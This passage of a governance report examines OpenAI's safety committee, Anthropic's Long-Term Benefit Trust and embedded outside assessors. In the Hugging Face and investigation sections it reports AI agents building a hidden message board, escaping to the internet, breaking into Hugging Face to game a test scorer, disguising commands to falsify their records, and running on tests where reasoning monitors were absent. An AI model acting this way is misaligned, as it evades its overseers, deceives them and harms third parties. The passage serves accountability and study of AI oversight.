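- The committee can require safeguards and can halt a release, even if the model falls within the risk thresholds at which OpenAI would otherwise release it.
- The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board and not on the commercial one. He may observe every meeting of the commercial board and its committees. He receives the information that the company regularly shares with that board, and anything more it shares with them about the safety and security of AI.
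- On questions of safety and security, the commercial directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' returns.
- Within a year, at least one more director must serve on the nonprofit's board alone.

The most important of these is the power to halt a model even if it meets the company's safety thresholds. OpenAI writes those thresholds, and a committee that could only enforce them could not halt a model because of a danger they left out.

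In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. But OpenAI has now made these promises to a state. It must notify California's attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority. The memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing, and a San Francisco court settles disputes. If OpenAI stripped its committee of power, a public official could take the company to court, whereas Meta's Oversight Board can rely only on Meta's promise.

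Delaware's version is similar. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the commercial board.

Critics doubted that the nonprofit would use its control. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called that control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, thinks the settlement is better than earlier proposals that would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But many of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the commercial board, and she told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

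Every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the commercial board in early September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of lawyers and campaigners that opposed the restructuring. By its count, six of the nonprofit's ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Two of the six, appointed in July, run companies that buy OpenAI's products. The memorandum requires most commercial directors to be independent but lets the commercial board decide who qualifies.

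The chair's right to information also has a gap. As an observer, Kolter receives what the company gives its commercial directors, so if managers tell those directors nothing about a problem, he is in the position Toner described. The nonprofit has a stronger right elsewhere in the memorandum. It can demand staff, research and access to models from the commercial company, free of charge, where it reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

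That clause could give the committee its own investigators. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode, a frequent critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. Ten months later he co-wrote Not For Private Gain's audit, which found no public evidence that anyone at the nonprofit worked full-time on overseeing the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, had testified in Musk's lawsuit that the commercial company "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". If Taylor sees the nonprofit that way, that may help explain why it hired grantmaking staff first.

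### How a release reaches the committee

After the Safety Advisory Group has given its advice and Altman or his delegate has approved a launch, company leaders brief the committee. Its members can ask for more data, request a delay, require another safeguard or halt the release. If the company refused to comply, the nonprofit could enforce its contract or replace the commercial directors, and California could go to court.

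It is unclear whether OpenAI can release a model if the committee does nothing. A right of approval suggests that the model cannot be released until the members agree, while a power to halt suggests that it can be released unless they object. The second arrangement would make a busy or badly informed committee much weaker. The answer depends on the contract between the nonprofit and the company, which OpenAI has not published. OpenAI also has not explained which decisions count as "safety and security" decisions. Launching a model presumably counts, but restarting an internal test after an accident may not.

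OpenAI's rules did not match the agreement. Not For Private Gain pointed out that in September 2026 the Preparedness Framework still dated from April 2025, before the restructuring, and did not include the committee's power to stop a release that the framework's thresholds allow.

For a long time, nobody outside knew whether the committee had ever intervened. Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether it had halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential. In May 2026, he testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had "formally requested a delay of models" twice and that its requests for information had held up a launch "many other times". He added that the company had not resisted.

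This is good evidence that the committee does more than receive briefings, but it is less clear how much more. In the testimony that the coalition cites, Kolter did not say which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what OpenAI changed as a result. The lack of resistance is less informative than a refusal would have been, because it could mean either that the company respects the committee or that the committee has asked only for what the company could easily give.

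Even so, the committee seems to have avoided the kind of employee and investor revolt that defeated the board in 2023. Delaying a launch by a few weeks gives employees and investors little reason to revolt, so the committee may find its smaller power easier to use than the board's larger one. This could change if the committee blocked an important model for months, especially once OpenAI has public shareholders. The company plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that the committee's contractual rights will remain in force after the sale.

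### The members, and Paul Christiano

None of the committee's four members from September 2024 worked for OpenAI. Kolter can question how a test is designed, Nakasone led US Cyber Command, the military's hacking and network-defence force, and Seligman was general counsel of Sony. D'Angelo has run Quora for years, but he is not strictly an outsider, because its chatbot service, Poe, is a major OpenAI customer. The coalition lists no such tie for Kolter, though he has known OpenAI's founders since at least 2015, when he attended the company's launch party. All four had other careers, and a part-time committee without staff can examine only a limited amount of what the company sends it.

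Paul Christiano, a specialist in AI alignment, joined the committee in September 2026. He also became a director of the nonprofit and a non-voting observer on the commercial board. He is the kind of practitioner whom critics of insider oversight worry about. At OpenAI he had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method now widely used by AI companies that trains models on people's judgements of their answers.

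His appointment came weeks before the deadline for a second director who serves only the nonprofit, and it satisfies Delaware's wording. California's memorandum refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director", which, read strictly, could mean someone who was already on the board in 2025. OpenAI would have had to move an existing director off the commercial board to meet that reading.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) explained that he accepted because of the risks he sees in AI development. He believes that AI systems may soon automate AI research, which could produce more algorithmic progress in six months than the field has made in nearly a decade. Developers also train their agents to maximize reward, which could lead the agents to undermine human control and hide what they have done. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss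 of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and stressed that these were rough personal estimates.

Christiano did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He said his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices.

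Christiano spent four years at OpenAI and says in public that it is not doing enough, which counts against the argument that practitioners have persuaded themselves the risks are manageable. Shared assumptions could still affect him in less obvious ways. For example, he may judge a training method more kindly because he helped invent it. He asks the public to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but the committee he joined keeps its proceedings confidential, so by his own standard the public has little basis for judging it.

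Christiano is still a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests advanced models, and his recusals apply to that job. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he will take no part there in anything related to OpenAI or in evaluating any company's models. This avoids the obvious conflict of testing OpenAI's rivals for the government while helping to oversee OpenAI, but it also means the government loses a leading specialist from its evaluations.

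### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack began in training runs that OpenAI did not plan to turn into a product. In May 2026, agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving each other notes in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. They also found a way to reach the internet through it, and an internal team noticed some of this activity late that month, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

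On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. A week later the agents' activity crashed Artifactory. OpenAI closed the flaws it had found and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems in search of answers to the test. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made the break-in public, OpenAI connected it to its agents. Axios concluded in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had missed, or failed to act on, several warning signs.

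An overseer might want to question two of these decisions, to let the test run in June and to restart testing in July. But staff made them in days or hours, too quickly for any part-time committee to review each one. A committee could have helped earlier by asking how OpenAI protected its internal tests.

OpenAI had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used them on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these hacking tests. It also ran the tests without other protections that apply to the models its customers use. OpenAI later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. To find the gap, a committee member would have had to ask for a list of tests that ran without monitors. Kolter or Nakasone had the background to think of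 asking, and a lay member with a good adviser might have as well.

The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype, so a committee that examined only launches would never have received a report on it. The Safety and Security Committee's formal remit covers the safety and security of "model development and deployment", which includes the internal tests. OpenAI's legally enforceable commitments were narrower. In May 2026 the company had published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European rules, and California can fine it for breaking the framework. Not For Private Gain objects that the framework applies largely to models deployed outside the company.

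The public evidence of what the committee knew begins after the attack. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced a review "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee" and reported that it was regularly briefing the committee on new controls and their effects. A week later it promised to go over the completed review with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's long August account of the attack describes what the engineers, agents and outside investigators did, but does not mention the committee. In September, Not For Private Gain wrote that nobody outside the company knew whether the committee had played any part in the events before the attack, or whether OpenAI had told it about the earlier escapes.

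The committee may well not have known that agents had built a message board. By OpenAI's account, another team had seen the message board in May, but even the leaders who handled the July crash did not realise that it existed or why it mattered. If those leaders did not know, the directors probably did not either. In that case, the committee needed a rule that certain events, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission, be reported to it automatically. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must report a concern and on who may stop a run or approve its restart, but it has not announced a role for the committee in those rules.

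### The pauses in training and the dropped release

On 7 August, OpenAI announced a delay to Astra's development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August, it disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on models it planned to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and restarted it on 28 August. In Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company wanted to be "extremely confident" that it understood what its models could do.

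These costly decisions are what one would hope to see from a company under effective oversight, but a frightened company might also have made them on its own after its agents had broken into another firm. The framework called for the slowdown on Astra, and the attack gave OpenAI's managers an obvious reason to stop training. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn is just as hard to attribute. The committee could have insisted on it, or Altman could have made it on the advice of his staff and told the committee afterwards.

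OpenAI's public framework contained no safeguards for models at the Critical level, because OpenAI intended to add them before any model reached it. OpenAI then rated Astra Critical without having added them, and Not For Private Gain argues that the company was improvising its protections when it needed them. In 2024 OpenAI had promised that the committee would approve the rules for launches, and its members could see from the public documents that a section was missing. Either they did not raise it, or they did and the company failed to fill the gap in time.

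### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI's commercial company and the nonprofit that controls it. A year earlier he had agreed not to oppose the restructuring, partly because he was relying on the nonprofit's oversight. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about how closely it supervised its tests. Bonta blames a culture that put growth and speed before safety, and calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable".

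Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and has obstructed his investigation, answering subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet tested these allegations. The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as a loss of control, since it could include both brief, harmless escapes and serious intrusions.

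The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reported the claims alongside OpenAI's earlier statements about the attack. The company had called it a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments, tighter controls on agents and more spending on monitoring. OpenAI's August account also contains the beginnings of a defence, as the company maintains that it had tested the isolated environment and that the agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws.

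That defence is stronger for May than for July. OpenAI may not have been able to foresee the first escape, but by 7 July its own staff had seen agents reach the internet, pass each other messages and take over an internal system. Whether OpenAI as a company knew enough to foresee the attack depends partly on who received those reports. Judging the committee also requires knowing who received them.

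Bonta's lawyers quote a warning of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" and attribute it to current and former OpenAI employees, but the words come from Christiano's statement explaining why he was joining the board. If the case proceeds, the state could ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over the committee's minutes and briefings. OpenAI could also publish an account voluntarily. The memorandum requires the commercial company to report every year on its progress towards the mission, and Not For Private Gain has asked the company to disclose in the first report when it told the committee about each incident and how the members responded.

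## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes most of the company's directors, who can overrule or replace the chief executive. Unlike OpenAI's safety committee, the trust cannot halt the release of a model. The trustees own no shares in Anthropic, and only one of the eight people who have served had done technical AI research professionally. The trust is therefore an ongoing test of whether non-practitioners can oversee a leading AI developer.

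### How the trust gets its power

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and set up their company as a public benefit corporation, the form that OpenAI's business took in 2025. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) argues that this form is not enough, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, which gives directors good reason to put stockholders first. Anthropic therefore created a trust that would hold stock but have no interest in profit.

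In 2023 Anthropic added a special class of share, Class T, to its charter and gave it to the trust. Class T pays nothing and carries no vote on ordinary shareholder business, but it lets the trust elect and remove certain directors. The number of these directors was to grow over time and as Anthropic raised money, reaching a majority of the board by 2027.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is legally a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries. The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can sue trustees who neglect them, but a purpose trust has none, so its founding agreement has to give somebody else the right to enforce it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that this right went to the company itself and to groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. If the trustees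 stopped caring about safety, the people best placed to take them to court would be those with money in Anthropic. At OpenAI, by contrast, California's attorney general can enforce the safety committee's powers.

### The trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the trust's legal designers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the same procedure. Anthropic has since added that trustees choose new members "in consultation with the company". It pays trustees only for their time and service, with no equity or share of profits.

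| Trustee | Background | Time on the trust |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity | Since 2023 |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a charity that runs health programmes in poor countries | Joined 2023, has left |
| Zach Robinson | Interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity that supported effective altruism projects | Joined 2023, has left |
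| Jason Matheny | Head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute | 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment researcher, formerly at OpenAI | 2023 to 2024 |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security; earlier at the State Department and National Security Council | Since 2025 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Legal scholar and former judge of California's Supreme Court | Since January 2026 |
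| Ben Bernanke | Economist and former chair of the US Federal Reserve | Since 2026 |

Christiano, now on OpenAI's safety committee, is the only practitioner on the list. Matheny and Cuéllar had worked on AI policy, which is useful experience but doesn't prepare someone to spot a badly designed test. Anthropic describes the trust in its share prospectus as a body with expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". By autumn 2026 the trust had four members instead of the intended five, and none was an AI safety researcher.

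The ban on equity may be part of the reason. Many of the people who know most about testing advanced models work or have worked for AI developers, so they often hold shares. The ban can therefore exclude experts, although Christiano's appointment shows that an expert can meet the requirement.

Bernanke ran the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, so few people have more experience of making emergency decisions with poor information. But Anthropic plans to have him work mainly on research into how AI affects the economy. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who went through the prospectus line by line, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the trust looks like a good governance body, "not an AI safety body".

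### The votes in the 2026 prospectus

Anthropic filed for a stock market listing on 26 October 2026 and began trading on 19 November. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for investors, describes how control is divided between the trust and the founders. The trust elects four of the seven directors. The founders control a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder business, including the election of the other three directors.

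Public investors buy Class A shares, which have one vote each and together carry the remaining 49.9% of the general vote. The founders also own many Class A shares. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder's personal holding carries 1.6% of the total vote after the listing. The seven holdings add about 11 points, bringing the founders' combined share of the general vote to roughly 61%. Employees receive Class E shares, which vote only on a few matters, and strategic business partners mostly hold Class N shares, which normally have no vote.

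Founder LLC, which the seven founders own, holds the Class F share. Each founder has one vote and the majority decides, so any four can direct the 50.1%. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that if they cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders. A founder can lose their place by leaving the company, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. The Class F share starts to expire once only two founders or their successors remain, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

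### A dispute over a dangerous model

If Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wants to release a model that the trustees think is too dangerous, they cannot order him to stop. Popular AI reads the prospectus as explicitly denying them authority over daily management and strategy. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* noted that they cannot dismiss him themselves either. They can advise him and put their case to the four directors they elected. If all four agree, those directors can outvote the other three and tell Amodei to hold the model back, or appoint a new chief executive.

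The four directors do not take orders from the trust, though. Each has a legal duty to use their own judgement, and if one sides with management, the release goes ahead by four votes to three. The trust could then replace that director, but perhaps not before the release.

*Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong (loops, 2026), reports that Jay Kreps, one of the directors elected by the trust, resigned in May 2026 and that his seat was still vacant on 7 October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. Under the company's charter at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. So for at least four months, the trust's directors could not have stopped a release that Amodei and the other two shareholder-elected directors wanted.

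If the founders wanted to withhold a profitable model that investors wanted to sell, the investors would have almost no formal way to stop them. They could not pass a resolution against the founders' votes or replace any director. Anthropic warned them in the prospectus that its decisions might conflict with their financial interests. The arrangement therefore protects cautious founders from investor pressure much better than it protects the public if the founders are not cautious.

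### Changing or overruling the trust

In a 2023 announcement, Anthropic called the trust an experiment. It expected the trustees to agree to most amendments, but under what it called a failsafe, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power. Anthropic did not give the percentages in the announcement.

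*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objects that stockholders can overrule the trust, so it has not been shown to be able to do anything they dislike. The strength of this objection depends on the share of votes needed to overrule the trust, which is not available. If it were 90%, a few principled investors could protect the trust, but at 60%, two or three large investors might be able to dissolve it.

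loops found no such override in the charter that Anthropic amended in September 2026. Under that charter, the trust's special share could become an ordinary one only with the consent of the trustees and a supermajority of several classes of shareholder. The failsafe therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public. The trust also appeared to be party to a separate voting agreement, which was not public either and might have limited its choice of directors.

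The listing changed whose support matters most in overriding the trust. In June, before Anthropic had published its terms, Fortune (2026) described a paper arguing that Anthropic's model was better than OpenAI's and noting that a supermajority of investors held a termination power. Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as now allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees support them. This keeps the power away from outside investors but gives much of it to the managers the trust is supposed to check.

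The trust's remaining protection depends on Anthropic's employees. They may care more about safety than a pension fund would, and could refuse to help the founders remove a trust that was doing its job. But they also own shares and work for the founders. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, nearly all the staff sided with him. Stokel-Walker, who discussed the trust with Kevin Frazier, an AI law specialist at the University of Texas, concluded that changing the structure would need substantial agreement among several parties.

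### What the trustees see and whether they decide on releases

The 2023 terms entitle the trust to advance notice of actions that could significantly alter the company. loops gives two examples from the charter: the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. The notice gives the trustees time to act through their directors, but no veto. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, described the trust as opaque and able to stop company decisions, though under the 2023 terms it could do so only through the board.

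Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which does much the same job as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, has given the trustees more information about safety decisions. Under the version in force in 2025, Amodei and another executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. Before going ahead, they had to send their decision and the evidence for it to the board and the trust. The trustees could read this material and object, but they depended on management to write it.

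The board also had to consult the trust before it changed the policy. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This was the largest change to Anthropic's safety commitments since the trust began. The trust could not have blocked it, because consultation gave it no veto and its directors were not yet a majority of the board.

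Anthropic does not publish the trustees' advice, so outsiders do not know whether they supported the rewrite, opposed it or had little to say. Their position would be unusually good evidence about lay oversight. The argument for the change was that a pause by one company achieves little if its rivals carry on, which depended partly on strategy and partly on how dangerous the models were. Trustees from public policy and national security could assess the strategy themselves but would have needed specialist help to assess the danger.

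It is also unclear when, if ever, management must take a release to the board. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen an explicit mandate for management to defer to the directors on such a decision. The board has a safety and risk committee, which could be the natural place to make it. In October its members were Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

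Neither of them comes from the AI industry, but Narasimhan has relevant experience. Anthropic credits him with overseeing the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. A drug company has to decide whether its own trials show that a product is safe enough to sell, and then persuade a regulator who has seen many bad trials. He would know to ask what a test was unable to detect, but he would still need somebody to explain how a model might behave differently when it recognises a test.

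### What the trust has done

The trust's only known actions are appointments to Anthropic's board. It was due to elect its first director in 2023, but Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent, did not join until May 2024. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed in 2025 and Liddell in early 2026. When Narasimhan joined in April 2026, the trust's directors made up a majority of the board for the first time, ahead of the 2027 deadline. Kreps's resignation the next month, probably because of a conflict of interest, ended that majority.

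Leaving that seat empty for so long is a poor sign in a body whose main job is to fill seats. The trustees may have been searching carefully, and candidates without conflicts of interest are hard to find because Anthropic does business with so much of the economy. Even so, the seat was empty during a summer when Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

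There is no public case of the trust removing a director or opposing Amodei. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and told investors that it had chosen not to build image and video generators to save its computing power for research and safety. The trustees may have encouraged these decisions, but the founders may equally have made them alone, since they started the company to be more careful than its rivals.

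The best defence of the trust is that its power does not depend on executives taking its advice. Google could ignore its advisory council, and Axon could announce a product without asking its ethics board. Amodei can ignore the trustees' advice too, but only while four directors whom the trustees can replace are willing to let him. An executive who knows this may consult the trustees early and drop a plan before any dispute starts. The public would see no sign of this influence, so outsiders could not distinguish it from a power that nobody dared to use.

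### The pressure of a public listing

Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the trust was among "the most interesting corporate governance experiments we've seen". He also called choosing five people for such a job "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped to choose the first trustees, which in his view could either preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Only Shah remains from that group, but the later trustees were chosen through a series of elections that began with it.

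Roberto Tallarita is more sceptical of such arrangements in general. On paper, the trust meets his condition for a lasting safety body, a counterweight to the chief executive, because it can change the majority of the board that Amodei answers to. His research also raises a problem that voting rights do not solve. In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), he and Lucian Bebchuk argued that company leaders have strong incentives to serve shareholders and weak ones to protect anyone else at shareholders' expense. Tallarita discussed what could make a safety commitment last when it conflicts with profit in Frazier (2026), *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure, November 10*, a podcast recorded shortly before the listing.

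The trustees have no shares, but the directors they elect may. Hastings has 9,410 shares, and a charitable fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million worth in the offering, Financial Express reported. Liddell was considering a purchase of about $3 million. If the share price rose, the fund's holding would not make Hastings richer, but he would have more to give away. Directors who had to vote for a safety decision that cut Anthropic's value could therefore lose money, while the trustees would not.

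Investors can also put pressure on a company without outvoting anyone. Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares, so a fall in the share price makes it harder to keep employees. Disappointed shareholders can also sue. According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus describes a plan to use AI to speed up the development of better AI, and warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A trustee who wanted to slow that work would be asking directors to give up something the company had told investors it needed.

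Stock exchange rules add little protection. Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because of the trust's power over the board, which exempts it from some requirements. Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors, according to KSL. Financial Express noted that its audit and pay committees consist entirely of independent directors.

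The trust should become more powerful as the founders leave. Once the founders' special share is gone, the board will split into three groups whose members serve three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. By then the trustees will have been choosing their own successors for years. They may also have to judge the company's models without the founders, who are currently the board's main source of technical knowledge.

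## Outside assessors working inside AI companies in 2026

The *embedded assessors* who began working inside AI companies in 2026 are researchers from outside organisations. They know how to test a model and read its training records, but they have no vote on its release. Anthropic's trustees, by contrast, can replace directors, but most of them cannot judge a model's safety tests themselves. The assessors' effectiveness depends on what the company lets them see and publish.

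OpenAI has given outside groups early versions of its models to test since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged assessments of abilities such as deception and hacking. Outside testers usually had limited time with the model and little information about how the company had trained it.

### Six days at OpenAI

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in three researchers: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes what they found and the conditions they worked under.

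The researchers were originally due to spend two days at OpenAI's offices in late July. They pointed out gaps in their data, and OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for six days in total, which greatly improved the evidence. At first they had about 285 transcripts (records of what an agent did and how it reasoned), which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. It had found these with a simpler search for any agent that used the unauthorised message board. The researchers also had 1.2 million entries from the board and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. Nor could they question the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and closed it to its own researchers too.

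Assessors who accept the records a company hands them cannot easily tell what is missing. To check for gaps, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked in the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They estimated that they had transcripts for a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it, so they could have altered the messages. The researchers thought this unlikely but could not rule it out.

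About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had first reported that its agents broke in to steal the solutions to a hacking test. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents attacked mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. Faults in the test had given many of the agents impossible tasks, and within hours they had worked out how to generate the answers without doing the hacking. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have stopped agents that already had them.

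The agents had also looked for ways to falsify their own records. About 7% of the transcripts contained commands that an agent had disguised as something else, though only in small and obvious trials. OpenAI's report on the attack drew partly on the researchers' work, so the company evidently learned something from it.

The investigation was limited to seven questions agreed in advance: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed. The day before, METR had called for investigations to also cover how an agent's motives arose in training. OpenAI and the researchers left that out, along with the effectiveness of the safeguards and OpenAI's handling of the attack. The researchers therefore did not examine the company's decisions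 to let the test run in June and to restart testing in July.

### Using an OpenAI model to investigate OpenAI's agents

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than three people could read. The researchers had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the researchers checked samples by hand but often had to trust the rest.

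The agents made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The agent that summarised the transcript did not make clear that the submission was deceptive. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt wrote on X that such analyses were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

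Sol also had a conflict of interest, because copies of it had taken part in the events, and 122 of the transcripts from the last visit were theirs. The researchers noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught one. A model from another developer would have reduced this risk, although OpenAI might have refused to send its records to a competitor.

METR took no fee from OpenAI, but the researchers used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI also let them use Sol ten times as fast and turned off the safeguards that had stopped it from analysing hacking material. Without that help, they could not have covered so much data in six days.

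OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the scope and terms. The researchers' private report to the company quoted the agents' reasoning word for word more than 100 times, and OpenAI allowed 30 such quotations in public. The researchers say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

The investigators also made the unusual admission that concern about future access affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, because a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in again. They stand by their conclusions. But a ban on payment does not remove this kind of pressure, which affects honest people who want more investigations.

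Nobody at OpenAI had to act on the report, but people with more power could use it. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony about the attack to the US Senate on 30 September. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which has no known investigators of its own, could ask for the fuller private version.

### The September pledges and Anthropic's agreement with METR

On 12 September Dario Amodei proposed in an essay that AI companies bring outside evaluators into their offices, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same and give the evaluators "employee-like access", according to the US public radio network NPR.

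OpenAI set out its plans ten days later, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Assessors would examine the company's safety cases for training, testing, internal use and release. They would check whether the evidence held up and whether staff had followed each safety case's conditions. Others would attack the safeguards with partial knowledge of how they worked. Developers would have time to fix problems before publication and could ask for redactions. A delay makes sense when a report describes a security hole that a criminal could use, but a report that appears only after the model's release cannot influence the decision to release it.

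Anthropic announced its arrangement in mid-October. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

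METR seems to have had some bargaining power. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published, because they feared losing trade secrets. The day before the announcement, METR publicly asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and disclosure of limits on access. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more willing to agree. METR also said its report would describe its scope, access and limitations.

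Anthropic is building three levels of access for outside assessors, and only METR has the highest. Assessors at the lowest level study a narrow question and need the company's permission to publish. One of them, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Assessors at the middle level will see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions they can dispute. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and was in talks with Hugging Face.

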